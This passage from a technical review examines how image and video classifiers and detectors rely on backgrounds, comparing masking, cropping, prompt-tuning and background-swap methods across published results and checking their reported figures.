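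An independent test gave mixed results. In *A^2*, Rammohan, Ha and Vondrick (2026) reran Test-Time Reasoning on ViT-L/14, starting from the published code, and compared it with their own cropping method. The figures are worst-group accuracy, except for MetaShift Animals, where they are accuracy on the worst of eight classes.

| Test set | Untreated | Test-Time Reasoning | Attention-guided crop |
|---|---|---|---|
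| Waterbirds | 46.9% | 76.9% | 64.5% |
| Spawrious, one-to-one | 82.0% | 70.2% | 85.0% |
| Spawrious, many-to-many | 82.1% | 83.6% | 85.4% |
| MetaShift, cat or dog | 88.8% | 82.7% | 88.8% |
| MetaShift Animals | 58.8% | 49.1% | 54.7% |

Test-Time Reasoning raised accuracy by 30 points on Waterbirds but lowered it on three of the other four sets. On MetaShift Animals, average accuracy also fell, from 90.4% to 69.2%. Rammohan and colleagues slightly exceeded the original result on Waterbirds but could not match the one for cats and dogs. Some of the losses may come from settings that suit other data, since Lu and colleagues used queues of 12 to 50 images depending on the test set.

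The rival method crops a 128-pixel square around the area that a small vision model, trained on unlabelled images, attends to most. CLIP then classifies the crop. This improved results less on Waterbirds but did little harm elsewhere, perhaps because a crop keeps some context and doesn't cut into the object's outline. Small models located the object better than large ones. In one family of models, the smallest placed 76.7% of its attention inside the bounding box around the bird, while the largest, with 320 times as many parameters, placed 57.7% there.

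Finding the object is easier in Waterbirds than it would be in practice, because most of the birds are near the centre of the image. With a classifier trained on the crops, Rammohan and colleagues obtained a worst-group accuracy of 78.7% by always cropping the centre and 80.4% by using attention-guided crops. On the 58 images whose birds were furthest from the centre, overall accuracy was 84.5% with the fixed crop and 91.4% with the attention-guided crop.

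Attention also fails when the label concerns only part of the main object. On CelebA, a classifier using attention-guided crops recognised blond hair in 23.3% of blond men, compared with 31.1% for a classifier using the whole picture. Training a small additional network to direct attention to the hair raised the crop-based classifier's figure to 66.1%, but this training requires labelled examples.

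### Making the background neutral

Wu and Cai's method, SegDebias, neutralises the background rather than deleting it. It blanks out the object, adjusts the rest of the image until it resembles every class prompt equally, and puts the object back. In bird images, it finds the bird with a text-guided detector and traces its outline with a segmentation model. For hair colour, it gets the outline from a model that labels the parts of a face.

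The published objective for the adjustment is:

min_δ Σ_{i<j} [cos(z + δ, t_i) − cos(z + δ, t_j)]²

Here z is the embedding of the picture without the bird, t_i is the embedding of the prompt for class i, and δ is the change to z. The sum is zero when the similarity to every prompt is the same. But the formula for the final picture adds the same δ to the background's pixels. An embedding in this version of CLIP has 768 numbers and a 224-pixel colour picture has about 150,000, so the same δ cannot be added to both. The intended method is probably to change the pixels and recompute the embedding after each step, since the paper also limits δ to the background region, and an embedding has no regions.

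A balanced background can still influence the answer once the bird is restored, because the method doesn't address the interaction between bird and scene. Blanking out the bird also leaves a hole in its shape. If a duck-shaped hole raises the score for "waterbird", the method will compensate by shifting the surroundings towards "land bird", and that shift remains after the duck is restored.

Neutrality is also harder to achieve with more classes, because each prompt after the first adds an equation. With 1,000 prompts there are 999 equations, more than the 768 numbers in the embedding, so an exact solution will not generally exist. Wu and Cai tested only two-class problems.

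On Waterbirds with ViT-L/14, SegDebias raised worst-group accuracy from 45.3% to 71.6% and average accuracy from 84.4% to 88.2%. In the same comparison, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% for a method that corrects the text prompts but needs a description of the shortcut. The SegDebias adjustment itself took less than 70 milliseconds per image on a data-centre GPU.

The smaller models gained less worst-group accuracy and lost average accuracy. For ViT-B/16, worst-group accuracy rose from 25.8% to 36.4%, while the average fell from 79.8% to 74.8%. For ViT-B/32, the worst group rose from 41.5% to 50.2% and the average fell from 69.1% to 61.1%. For hair colour on ViT-L/14, the worst group improved by 8.8 points and the average fell by 2.5. A user who cares mainly about overall accuracy on data like these would do better to use the smaller models without the method.

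### Why an empty background is not neutral

Wu and Cai also kept the bird and changed only what filled the background, which separates the effect of removing the scene from the effect of its replacement. All figures below are for ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds.

| Input | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Original picture | 45.3% | 84.4% |
| Bird alone, background blanked out | 56.5% | 88.9% |
| Bird on Gaussian noise | 33.9% | 60.2% |
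| Bird repainted onto a random noisy background | 64.3% | 86.2% |
| Bird on a neutralised background | 71.6% | 88.2% |

With the background removed, CLIP still misclassified more than 40% of its worst group. Its worst-group accuracy of 56.5% and average accuracy of 88.9% together suggest that waterbirds are the weaker class. Once the background is blank, it should hardly matter whether the original scene was land or water, so the two groups of waterbirds should score about the same, and so should the two groups of land birds. Land birds make up about 78% of the test pictures, so if they scored 56.5%, the average could not exceed 66%. If waterbirds scored 56.5% instead, land birds would have to score around 98% to produce the reported average.

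With a blank background, CLIP classifies nearly half of the waterbirds as land birds but almost never classifies land birds as waterbirds. CLIP cannot mark pixels as missing, so it encodes a blank area like any other part of the image, and the resulting vector can lie closer to one class prompt than to another. With two classes, even a small constant difference shifts all the borderline birds to the same class.

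The fill must account for much of the variation in worst-group accuracy, which ranged from 33.9% to 71.6% across the edited versions, because the prompts and the birds were the same in every version. Some of the tilt might still come from the prompts or the birds.

Gaussian noise did worse than the original scenery. The same calculation gives about 34% for waterbirds and 68% for land birds, an average of 51%, which is about the same as guessing. The noise seems to have favoured one class and also hidden the difference between the birds. This row contains an error, because the paper reports a gap of 18.3 points between the average and the worst group, but its figures for the two differ by 26.3. Correcting either figure to fit the stated gap would still leave the mean of the two classes within about five points of 50%.

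The repainted birds also have noise backgrounds, yet their worst-group accuracy is 30 points higher. Wu and Cai describe the first fill as Gaussian noise of strength 0.1 and the second only as a randomly sampled noisy background, so the cause of the difference is unclear. "Replaced the background with noise" is evidently too vague for anyone to repeat the experiment. Blurring has a similar problem because its effect depends on its strength. When Lu and colleagues compared types of mask, they applied a 51-pixel blur three times to hide the scene.

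Neutralising raised worst-group accuracy by 15 points compared with the bird alone, but average accuracy fell slightly, from 88.9% to 88.2%. Accuracy rose for waterbirds and fell for land birds, so much of the benefit came from moving errors from one class to the other. Another way to correct a bias towards one class would be to classify the fill without the bird and subtract that score, as the total direct effect does with a real background.

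Masking works much better on some tasks than on others. In *Spurious Feature Eraser*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025) masked the background in Waterbirds and in SpiderCrab, a set of generated pictures of spiders and crabs, each in the other's typical setting. With CLIP ViT-B/32, masking raised worst-group accuracy from 40.0% to 51.5% on Waterbirds and from 42.0% to 90.4% on SpiderCrab. A likely reason is that web captions often name spiders and crabs but seldom use the word "landbird". If CLIP only weakly associates a bird's body with its class name, removing the background cannot strengthen that association, and whatever fills the masked area has more influence on the answer.

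### Adjusting the prompts instead of the picture

SegDebias changes the background to suit fixed prompts. Ma and colleagues do the reverse, leaving the picture intact and tuning the prompts for each test image until its background favours no class. The words "a photo of a" become a short series of adjustable vectors, while the class name and the model's weights stay fixed. A segmentation model isolates the background, and CLIP assigns it a probability p_k for each of the K classes. The method then reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence between these probabilities and a uniform distribution:

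Σ_k p_k log(p_k / (1/K)) = log K − H(p)

H is the entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread. With two classes, a background that gives 90% and 10% has a divergence of 0.37, and one that gives 50% each has zero. Prompts that spread the probability evenly for every picture would also satisfy this objective, so the method rewards confident predictions on the rest of the picture. CLIP then classifies the complete original picture with the tuned prompts.

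Ma and colleagues compared this with plain masking and with test-time prompt tuning. The latter, a 2022 method, tunes prompts to make predictions more confident (lower in entropy) across random crops of the picture. CamelDeer is a generated dataset like SpiderCrab. The table gives worst-group accuracy for ViT-B/32.

| Test set | Untreated | Masked background | Low-entropy tuning | Spurious Feature Eraser |
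|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 40.0% | 51.5% | 34.4% | 65.3% |
| CamelDeer | 66.4% | 87.2% | 55.3% | 91.6% |
| SpiderCrab | 42.0% | 90.4% | 72.5% | 94.7% |

On the two generated sets, plain masking achieved most of the gain without any tuning. The researchers designed both sets to contain strong background shortcuts, which favours methods that remove them. The advantage also depends on the model. On Waterbirds with BLIP-2, another model that relates images to text, the eraser raised worst-group accuracy from 28.2% to 34.7%, while masking reached 35.1%. The eraser also lowered average accuracy from 57.7% to 55.6%.

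The method doesn't require an outline of the object. One variant treats the four corner squares of an 8 × 8 grid as background, assuming that no single corner should determine the classification. On bird species that CLIP often misclassifies, this raised accuracy from 12.1% to 26.2%. Even randomly chosen squares, which may include parts of the bird, gave higher accuracy than the untreated model.

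Low-entropy tuning lowered worst-group accuracy on two of the three sets. Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Fair Context Learning for Evidence-Balanced Test-Time Adaptation in Vision-Language Models*. They treat an image's embedding as the sum of evidence shared by several plausible classes and evidence unique to each class. Their example is a green sleeping bag on grass. Many random crops show the green texture, the long shape and the field, which also fit pictures of tanks. CLIP then predicts "tank" for many of the crops, and tuning for confidence strengthens the mistake.

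A majority vote among the crops doesn't solve this either. Voting reduces independent errors, but crops of the same field share the same misleading evidence.

Yun and colleagues propose a two-stage remedy. The first stage keeps the crops with the most confident predictions and takes a vote to produce a short list of candidate classes. The second blacks out random parts of the picture and records how much each candidate's probability drops, to map the areas that support each class. Multiplying two candidates' maps shows the areas that support both. The method tunes the prompts until those shared areas favour neither candidate, then votes again among the candidates.

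The first stage still relies on confidence. Yun and colleagues show that a crop in which the true class leads by a wide margin must have low entropy, but a crop can also have low entropy because the wrong class leads by a wide margin. If the first stage leaves "sleeping bag" off the short list, the second stage cannot recover it. Low-entropy tuning strengthens shortcuts in some cases, but the SpiderCrab result shows that it can also weaken them and help a great deal.

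### Choosing the right segment

Modern segmentation models can outline nearly everything in a picture, but the outline containing the object to classify still has to be chosen. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) study this choice in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*. Their method, OCCAM, uses a segmentation model to divide the picture into masks. It puts the contents of each mask on grey, crops to the outline and enlarges the result. CLIP classifies one of the resulting pictures.

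They select the mask in two ways. The first takes the mask that gives the true label the highest probability, which is possible only in an experiment. The second needs no label and takes the mask for which the predictions of five versions of CLIP are most certain on average. These are the results for ViT-L/14, with worst-group accuracy for the first two datasets and overall accuracy for the others. "Random backgrounds" is the set of composites by Xiao and colleagues in which each object has a background from a random class, and ImageNet-D contains generated pictures with unusual backgrounds.

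| Test set | Untreated | Mask chosen without the label | Mask chosen with the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 83.6% | 86.8% | 96.0% |
| UrbanCars | 87.2% | 95.2% | 100.0% |
| Random backgrounds | 91.9% | 88.6% | 95.2% |
| ImageNet-D | 17.6% | 60.4% | 68.0% |

Rubinstein and colleagues take their main results from the last column, which they present as a measure of what good masks make possible. Using the label to choose the mask gives the model several attempts, as does taking the best of 324 zooms. In a two-class task with five masks, random guessing would put at least one mask in the right class 97% of the time. They argue that the chosen mask is still usually close to the true object. When the mask is chosen without the label, the gain on Waterbirds shrinks from 12.4 points to 3.2, and accuracy on random backgrounds falls below that of the untreated model.

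OCCAM's baseline score on Waterbirds is also far above the 45.3% baseline for SegDebias, so their final accuracies are weak evidence of which method is better.

A standard test of mask selection did not predict the difference. On ImageNet pictures, the two rules separated true objects from background almost equally well, scoring 90.1% and 89.6%, where chance is 50%. Choosing by certainty goes wrong on pictures where the background produces a confident wrong answer, and a test on ordinary photographs may contain few of them.

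Rubinstein and colleagues also tried a version of CLIP that takes the mask as an additional input and leaves the background visible. Even with the mask chosen by label, it reached 89.1% on Waterbirds, compared with 96.0% for the grey background. Marking the object therefore reduced the background's influence less than removing the background did.

They then used the masks to examine CounterAnimal, on which untreated CLIP was 15.0 points more accurate for common backgrounds than for rare ones. Replacing every background with grey reduced the gap to 8.5 points. Backgrounds therefore seem to explain a little under half of the original gap, and the photographs with rare backgrounds may be harder for other reasons, such as the animal being less clearly visible.

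## Experiments that combine the object alone with the whole image

Removing the background also removes any information in it that helped the classifier answer correctly. A classifier can instead label the object and the whole image separately, and a rule then chooses between the two answers. The main test of this idea is RCOR (Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition), by Janouskova and colleagues. The basic form of the method needs no training. The paper reports accuracy for the object alone, the full image and the two combined on the same images, which shows how much accuracy is lost by discarding the context.

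The method grew out of an earlier paper by Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2024), *Bringing the Context Back into Object Recognition, Robustly*. That paper tried more ways of combining predictions, but on ImageNet it used the correct labels to find the objects.

### Choosing between the crop and the full image

RCOR has three stages. First, the detector OWLv2 draws boxes around anything that looks like an object, whatever its class. Each box gets an objectness score w, which measures how much its contents look like a distinct object. RCOR keeps the highest-scoring box and any others that score above 0.2, and crops the image to each one. Second, the classifier labels each crop and the full image. Its confidence p in a label is the probability it gives that label.

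Third, a fixed rule picks one label. It selects the crop k with the largest product w_k p_k, then compares that product with the full image's confidence, p_F, multiplied by the highest objectness score in the picture, w_1. The crop's label wins if

w_k p_k > w_1 p_F

and otherwise the full image's label stands. Suppose the selected crop has an objectness of 0.6 and a confidence of 0.7, which gives 0.42. If the top objectness is 0.8 and the classifier is 65% confident about the full image, the full image scores 0.52 and wins, even though the classifier was more confident about the crop. The crop would have needed a confidence of about 87%.

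When the selected crop is also the top-scoring box, the objectness scores cancel, so the final label is the answer with the higher confidence. This gives the right label for both the car and apple pictures, since CLIP's confidence was 80% for "car" and 46% for "plug", and was higher for "apple" than for "tennis ball".

The rule uses objectness weights because a classifier can be very confident about a fragment of an object. With an ImageNet-trained network, the combination scored 83.4% on ImageNet with the weights and 82.4% without them, and the full image alone also scored 82.4%. The rule does not detect misleading backgrounds, however, so a confident mistake can still determine the final prediction.

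### What the crop loses and the combination recovers

Janouskova and colleagues tested SigLIP2, a newer model of the same kind as CLIP, and a small ConvNeXt network trained on ImageNet labels. ImageNet-A contains photographs its makers selected because classifiers got them wrong. ObjectNet shows everyday objects with varied backgrounds, viewpoints and rotations. The last two columns give the change from the full image in percentage points.

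| Model and test set | Full image | Object only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP2, ImageNet | 82.1% | −5.0 | +0.3 |
| SigLIP2, Hard ImageNet | 74.4% | −17.1 | −1.3 |
| SigLIP2, ImageNet-A | 60.9% | +3.7 | +4.9 |
| SigLIP2, ObjectNet | 60.7% | −1.2 | +3.3 |
| ConvNeXt, ImageNet | 82.4% | −0.1 | +1.0 |
| ConvNeXt, Hard ImageNet | 81.3% | −4.9 | 0.0 |
| ConvNeXt, ImageNet-A | 10.4% | +19.6 | +15.3 |
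| ConvNeXt, ObjectNet | 25.7% | +13.6 | +12.2 |

For SigLIP2, cropping lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs, and combining the crop with the full image recovered nearly all of the loss. On ObjectNet, the combination was more accurate than either the crop or the full image alone, which is possible because the two fail on different pictures. ConvNeXt gained far more from cropping on the unusual pictures, but the combination lost some of that gain.

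The method also improved on its baseline by more than guided cropping improved on its own. With CLIP ViT-B/32, it added 2.5 points on ImageNet and 9.6 on ImageNet-A, while guided cropping added 1.1 and 2.6.

Cropping did little to close the gap between common and rare backgrounds on CounterAnimal. SigLIP2's gap was 9.5 points with full images and 7.9 with crops. This may be because the two groups also differ in ways that cropping can't remove. According to the 2024 paper, birds photographed against the sky are usually in flight and further away than birds on the ground, and some animals in the rare group are camouflaged.

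The results were worse for EVA-02, a large network and the strongest classifier in the study. The combination lowered its accuracy from 90.1% to 89.3% on ImageNet and from 90.0% to 87.3% on Hard ImageNet, though it added 2.4 points on ImageNet-A and 4.1 on ObjectNet. So the paper's claim to gain robustness without giving up useful context holds better for the smaller models than for EVA-02.

### How much of the gain is ordinary ensembling

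Combining two predictions, known as ensembling, usually helps even if neither has anything to do with backgrounds, because their errors partly cancel. Janouskova and colleagues concede that ensembling accounts for part of their gain. They don't say how much, but two comparisons give some idea.

A fixed crop of the centre, which needs no detector, raised ConvNeXt's accuracy on ObjectNet by 11.8 points, compared with 12.2 for the combination. It also achieved about half of the combination's gain on ImageNet and 5.1 of its 6.1 points on CounterAnimal's rare backgrounds. Locating the object made a large difference only on ImageNet-A, where the fixed crop gained 3.4 points and the combination gained 15.3. Such networks are normally tested with a centre crop, but the full-image baseline leaves it out, so some of the reported improvement comes from comparison with a slightly weakened baseline.

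For the other comparison, in the 2024 paper, Janouskova and colleagues trained separate networks on full images and on object crops. They compared an object network combined with a full-image network against two combined full-image networks, and chose the combining rule on validation data. The last row uses 226 pictures with unusual settings, such as a volleyball on snow.

| Test set | One full-image network | Two full-image networks | Object and full image |
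|---|---|---|---|
| Fungus species | 43.2% | 48.5% | 48.3% |
| Dog breeds | 90.3% | 91.1% | 92.2% |
| Hard ImageNet, unusual backgrounds | 81.3% | 82.9% | 88.8% |

On fungi, ensembling explains the whole gain. On the unusual backgrounds, it explains only a small part, but there the method had used the correct labels to find the objects. With automatic boxes, a combination of full image, object and background reached 83.6%, beating the two ordinary networks by less than two pictures in 226.

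The 2024 paper reports that combining the crop and the full image raised the accuracy of BioCLIP, a version of CLIP for biology, on fungi from 18.6% with the full image alone to 37.8%. The crop alone scored 16.9%. The 37.8% figure can't be right, because a rule that picks one of two answers is correct only when at least one of them is, so its accuracy can't exceed the sum of their accuracies, 35.5%. The 2025 paper instead reports a rise from 18.6% to 18.8%.

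### Boxes around the wrong thing

SigLIP2's score fell most on Hard ImageNet, which Janouskova and colleagues attribute to the detector. Its objects are smaller and less central than usual, so a detector that isn't given the class may well box something else. To test this, they used the correct label to help find the boxes, and ran ConvNeXt both before and after further training on crops. The full-image score is 81.3% throughout.

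| Hard ImageNet, ConvNeXt | Object only | Combined |
|---|---|---|
| Original network, automatic boxes | 76.4% | 81.3% |
| Original network, true-label boxes | 66.3% | 82.1% |
| Trained on crops, automatic boxes | 72.3% | 79.2% |
| Trained on crops, true-label boxes | 80.9% | 85.5% |

For the network trained on crops, better boxes changed the combined result from a loss of 2.1 points to a gain of 4.1, as the paper's explanation predicts. For the original network, the better boxes lowered object-only accuracy by ten points. Perhaps the automatic boxes included more of the surroundings, which this network had learned to use, or perhaps it had rarely seen such small objects cut out and enlarged. Either way, bad boxes are only part of the problem. EVA-02's results also suggest this, since its combined score on Hard ImageNet stayed below its full-image score even with true-label boxes.

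No matching test exists for SigLIP2's 17.1-point loss. In the 2024 paper, SigLIP2 lost only 2.5 points on Hard ImageNet crops when the true label guided the detector, and the combination gained 1.1 points. The two losses aren't directly comparable because the 2024 test used 15 classes and the later paper's used 1,000.

Many ImageNet pictures contain several objects but have only one label, and a true-label box also reveals which object that label refers to. With these boxes, the crop-trained ConvNeXt beat full-image classification by 3.6 points on ImageNet, but by only 0.5 points on a subset where several earlier label corrections agree. Most of the apparent benefit of perfect localisation therefore seems to come from pictures with ambiguous or doubtful labels.

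### When the background makes the classifier confident

Results on Spawrious show the weakness of a rule based on confidence. In this experiment, each of the four dog breeds had one kind of background in training and a different one in the test. A ConvNeXt scored 37.9% when trained on full images and 94.3% on the dog alone when trained on crops. Combining the two gave 83.0%. The full-image network had learned to make confident predictions from the background, and in many pictures these outweighed the predictions from the dog alone.

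In the 2024 paper, a rule that favours the crop did better on Spawrious. Keeping the crop's answer whenever its confidence passed a threshold gave 91.3%, compared with 76.7% for taking the more confident answer. The same rule was slightly worse on fungi, at 44.7% compared with 45.2%, because it uses the context less.

Using validation pictures to choose the rule didn't help, because they had the same backgrounds as the training pictures. The rule that did best on them scored 43.0% on the test pictures, no better than the full image alone. To protect against unfamiliar scenes, a user has to decide in advance how much to distrust the background, or find validation pictures from such scenes.

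Adding the full image to the crop reduced accuracy less for models that were less biased to begin with. SigLIP2, which was not trained on Spawrious, scored 95.3% with the full image, 96.5% with the crop and 96.4% with both. On the corrected version of Waterbirds, trained networks had a worst-group accuracy of 88.5% with the full image, 92.1% with the crop and 91.4% with both.

### Fungi and their habitats

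Some fungi grow only under certain trees or on certain materials, so the surroundings are legitimate evidence of the species. In the 2025 paper, the network trained on crops averaged 45.0% across species, compared with 47.6% for full images and 48.2% for the combination. BioCLIP lost 4.9 points when given only the crop.

At least part of the crops' lower accuracy in the earlier comparison may come from poorly placed boxes rather than from the missing habitat. When Janouskova and colleagues prompted the detector with "a mushroom", a larger network did slightly better on crops (44.0%) than on full images (43.5%).

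They also supplied the habitat directly, from the records that came with the photographs. If the picture and the habitat are independent once the species is known, Bayes' rule gives

p(species | picture, habitat) ∝ p(species | picture) × p(habitat | species)

This raised the average from 44.0% to 48.2% for crops and from 43.5% to 47.3% for full images. Habitat information helps, but the full-image network seems to have extracted little of it from the pixels, since the written record improved results for full images almost as much as for crops. The formula also suits crops better, because multiplying by the habitat term counts some evidence twice if the image already shows the habitat.

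Backgrounds can contain useful cues other than habitat. In one example, a network identified a mushroom correctly and with high confidence from the background alone, probably because a hand appeared both in the picture and in a training picture of the same species taken from nearly the same viewpoint. Janouskova and colleagues advise against eating a mushroom if the model has low confidence when given only the mushroom, however high its confidence on the whole picture.

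### The cost of removing context when the outline is exact

Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, used existing high-quality masks to cut objects out of ImageNet pictures and put them on black, white or noise. Across 35 models, accuracy fell by roughly 12 to 16 points, and badly placed boxes can't explain the loss because the outlines were accurate. The choice of fill made little difference, whereas it mattered a great deal in Wu and Cai's two-class bird test. With 1,000 classes, a fill that slightly resembles one of them probably changes the prediction in far fewer borderline cases.

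ConvNeXt lost only 0.1 points on RCOR's ImageNet crops. Unlike a cut-out, a rectangular crop keeps a strip of the real surroundings and the object's natural edges, which may explain much of the difference.

Removing the background reduces accuracy most for small objects. Meivar and Avidan (2026), in *Object-Only Is Not Context-Free*, tested ten vision models on finding another object of the same category among about 845,000 objects in everyday photographs. They greyed out everything around the query object and compared the results with those for the original image. The models kept between 28% and 67% of their full-image accuracy. On average, they kept 20% for the smallest third of objects and 80% for the largest. Without the surroundings, models matched a bench to an aeroplane and a frisbee to a cake.

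These figures overstate the information lost, because the pictures in the database kept their backgrounds. When a greyed-out query failed, its vector had typically moved closer to those of objects on plain backgrounds than to those of its own category, so the model was partly matching the grey. For RCOR, the results mean that the full image is most worth keeping when the object is small, which is also when a detector is most likely to miss it.

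Masking everything except one object can also help one model and hurt another. *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) tested this on two models that answer questions about pictures. Object recognition rose from 62% to 71% for LLaVA but fell from 91% to 76% for InternVL.

Background-only accuracy is harder to interpret, because a hole in the shape of the object reveals its outline. In the 2024 paper, networks trained on pictures with the dog blacked out still reached 51.3% accuracy across 120 breeds. When a rectangle covered the dog instead, accuracy fell to 7.8%, so most of the apparent background information came from the dog's silhouette. Leftover traces of the object, such as this silhouette, can distort the total direct effect.

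### Recognising actions with and without the scene

A study of video measures more clearly how much context helps, because it includes a network trained specifically without context. In *Seeing Beyond the Scene*, Zhou, Chung and Russakovsky (2025) trained networks to recognise 50 human actions from Kinetics, a collection of online videos. They trained one network on the full videos and another on videos showing only the person, with everything else black.

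Two more networks processed both versions in parallel and merged their features partway through, either by adding or stacking them. The last network learned a number α between −1 and 1 for each input, then multiplied the features by 1 + α where the person was and by 1 − α elsewhere.

Zhou and colleagues measured bias with videos that place a person doing one action in the setting of another, such as someone eating ice cream on a basketball court. The third column shows how often the network predicted the person's action, and the fourth shows how often it predicted the action that suits the setting. The last column gives accuracy on mimed actions, which lack the usual setting.

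| Input | Kinetics-50 | Names the person's action | Names the setting's action | Mimed actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full video | 49.9% | 9.6% | 23.4% | 6.9% |
| Person only | 23.5% | 23.3% | 2.1% | 9.5% |
| Both, added | 52.2% | 12.8% | 20.4% | 7.9% |
| Both, stacked | 51.5% | 12.8% | 19.8% | 8.3% |
| Learned weighting | 52.0% | 12.8% | 19.6% | 7.9% |

Removing the scene nearly eliminated the errors it caused but halved accuracy on ordinary videos. The network trained on person-only videos from the start, so unfamiliar input can't explain the drop. However, the mask also blacked out anything the person was holding, such as a violin, and kept only the person detected with the highest confidence.

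Using both inputs improved every measure slightly. With 2,485 test videos, the standard error of each accuracy on Kinetics-50 is about one point, so gains of 1.6 to 2.2 points are modest evidence of a benefit. All three combined networks still predicted the action associated with the setting more often than the action the person was performing.

Training on extra composites, with people pasted onto unrelated scenes, had a larger effect but brought back the trade-off. For the network that adds the two inputs, the share of answers that matched the setting fell from 20.4% to 7.7%, but accuracy on Kinetics-50 also fell, from 52.2% to 39.7%.

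Fukuzawa, Hara and colleagues (2025), in *Can masking background and object reduce static bias for zero-shot action recognition?*, found a similar trade-off with video models built on CLIP. When they masked backgrounds in the training videos with random colours, accuracy fell on ordinary Kinetics videos but rose on mimed actions, by more than five points for one model.

All of these remedies for video require training. Zhou and colleagues also tested large video question-answering models, which let a user change the input or instructions without retraining. The models chose among five answers, including the person's action and the action suggested by the setting. InternVL3 with 8 billion parameters chose the person's action 40.3% of the time and the setting's 48.8%. The version with 78 billion parameters chose the person's action more often, 45.7% of the time, but still chose the setting's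 48.4% of the time. Showing the model more frames led it to choose the person's action more often and the setting's less often.

Instructions helped somewhat. GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, chose the setting's action 51.4% of the time with a neutral question and 47.0% when told to consider only the person. (The paper puts this drop at 4.75 points, but its own figures give 4.41. The larger number belongs to a different prompt, which also lowered the share of correct answers.)

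Another model then wrote 20 prompts, using the scores of earlier ones as feedback. The best prompt cut the setting's share to 41.6% and raised the person's from 39.1% to 46.7%. That result is probably slightly inflated, because the prompt appears to have been chosen on the same videos used to report its score. The wording also had erratic effects. All 20 prompts were instructions to focus on the person or disregard the background, yet the setting's share ranged from 41.6% to 50.3%.

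## Experiments that swap backgrounds to audit a model

An auditor shows a model the same object in several pasted or generated scenes and compares the outputs. For a classifier, these are the predicted class and its confidence. For a detector, which also has to locate objects, the auditor checks whether it finds the object at all.

### ImageNet-9 and its composites

*Noise or Signal* established this design in 2020. Xiao and colleagues built a test set called ImageNet-9, with 450 pictures in each of nine classes, and made seven altered versions of it. Three hide the object by covering either its bounding box or its exact shape, and one keeps the object but makes the background black. The other three paste the object onto a background from its own class, from a random class, or from the next class in a fixed list.

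ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network trained on ImageNet, scored 96.2% on the original images, 82.3% with same-class backgrounds and 76.3% with random ones. The same-class swap kept the type of scene but lowered accuracy by 13.9 points, probably in large part because of cut edges and imperfect outlines. Changing the type of scene lowered it by another 6.0 points.

The accuracy gap between same-class and random backgrounds ranged from 6 to 14 points for networks trained on all of ImageNet, and from 13 to 22 points for networks trained only on the nine classes. Xiao and colleagues could not explain the difference between the two groups of networks. Training on finer classes narrowed the gap by only 2.3 points, and more training data had no noticeable effect.

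More recent encoders are still less accurate on random backgrounds than on same-class ones. *LeVLJEPA* (2026) compares three encoders of the same size trained on the same captioned images, each with a simple classifier fitted to the original ImageNet-9 pictures. They scored 96 to 97% on the originals, 89 to 91% on same-class backgrounds and 77 to 80% on random ones. These gaps of 11 to 12 points between same-class and random backgrounds are slightly smaller than the smallest gap among the nine-class networks of 2020. A larger model, the CLIP ViT-L/14 that Rubinstein and colleagues tested, scored 91.9% on random backgrounds.

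### Backgrounds chosen to cause errors

Xiao and colleagues also searched for the most misleading background for each object. For 87.5% of objects, they found at least one background that made the network predict the background's class. The most effective insect backgrounds made the network classify up to 52% of non-insect objects as insects.

The 87.5% figure describes the worst case, so it rises as more backgrounds are tried. If each background independently had a 0.1% chance of fooling a network, at least one of 2,000 backgrounds would fool it for 86% of objects. An audit should therefore report how often backgrounds cause errors, as well as whether any background does.

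Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, tested whether backgrounds that are hard for some models are also hard for others, using 40 ImageNet classifiers, eight kinds of object and eight kinds of background. Li used half of the classifiers to find the hardest pairing, in which each kind of object gets a different kind of background. The other half then classified new photographs, with an average accuracy of 43.7% on that pairing and 50.3% on random pairings.

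Two combinations, aeroplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea, caused most of this drop. Compared with a plain grey background, a building background lowered accuracy on aeroplanes by 51 points, while none of the backgrounds lowered accuracy on dogs by more than about 2 points. An audit that tested only dogs would have found almost no background dependence in the same classifiers.

As a control that other audits could copy, Li pasted each object back onto its own background and excluded from the comparison any classifier whose number of correct answers changed by more than 8 in 800. Only 14 of the 20 classifiers in the second half passed this check on the new photographs, so pasting alone can noticeably affect a model's accuracy.

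### Detectors that miss the object

A detector can fail by returning no box, as well as by naming a wrong class. In *ContextShift*, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) tested five detectors: Faster R-CNN, YOLO26M, Deformable DETR, RF-DETR and D-FINE. They started from 4,952 everyday photographs in the validation set of COCO 2017, a standard collection with outlined objects. Their stored dataset has 131,885 images, including copies of the originals and versions with an object moved, resized or rotated.

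One experiment replaced everything except the labelled objects with a simple pattern. The table gives average changes across the five detectors. Average precision is higher when a detector finds more of the objects and makes fewer false detections, and a value of 1 in the table means no change from the original photographs.

| New background | Missed objects | False detections | Relative average precision |
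|---|---|---|---|
| Solid colour | +13% | −41% | 0.95 |
| Smooth gradient | +20% | −37% | 0.91 |
| Low-frequency noise | +32% | −52% | 0.82 |

Solid colours did the least harm, and YOLO26M missed slightly fewer objects with them than before. Low-frequency noise, which consists of broad, blurry patches, did the most harm. False detections fell partly because an empty background contains fewer things to mistake for an object. The boxes the detectors still drew were about as well placed as before.

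Natural scenes caused far more misses. Zlotnikov and colleagues took 1,079 photographs, each with a single labelled object, and put each object into 30 scenes that contained no other detectable objects. Misses rose by 90% for Deformable DETR, by 152 to 184% for D-FINE, YOLO26M and RF-DETR, and by 227% for Faster R-CNN. These are relative increases, so a detector that originally missed 5% of objects would miss about 16% after a rise of 227%. In photographs with any number of objects, where the detectors missed more to begin with, misses of the object under test rose by 24 to 72%.

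Low confidence explains only a small part of the missed detections. In the scenes least associated with the object, the share of objects with any reasonably placed candidate box fell by 22.5%, while the confidence of the remaining candidates fell by only 3.3%. Lowering the confidence threshold therefore recovers some, but not most, of the missed objects. With the artificial patterns, confidence and the number of candidates fell by similar amounts.

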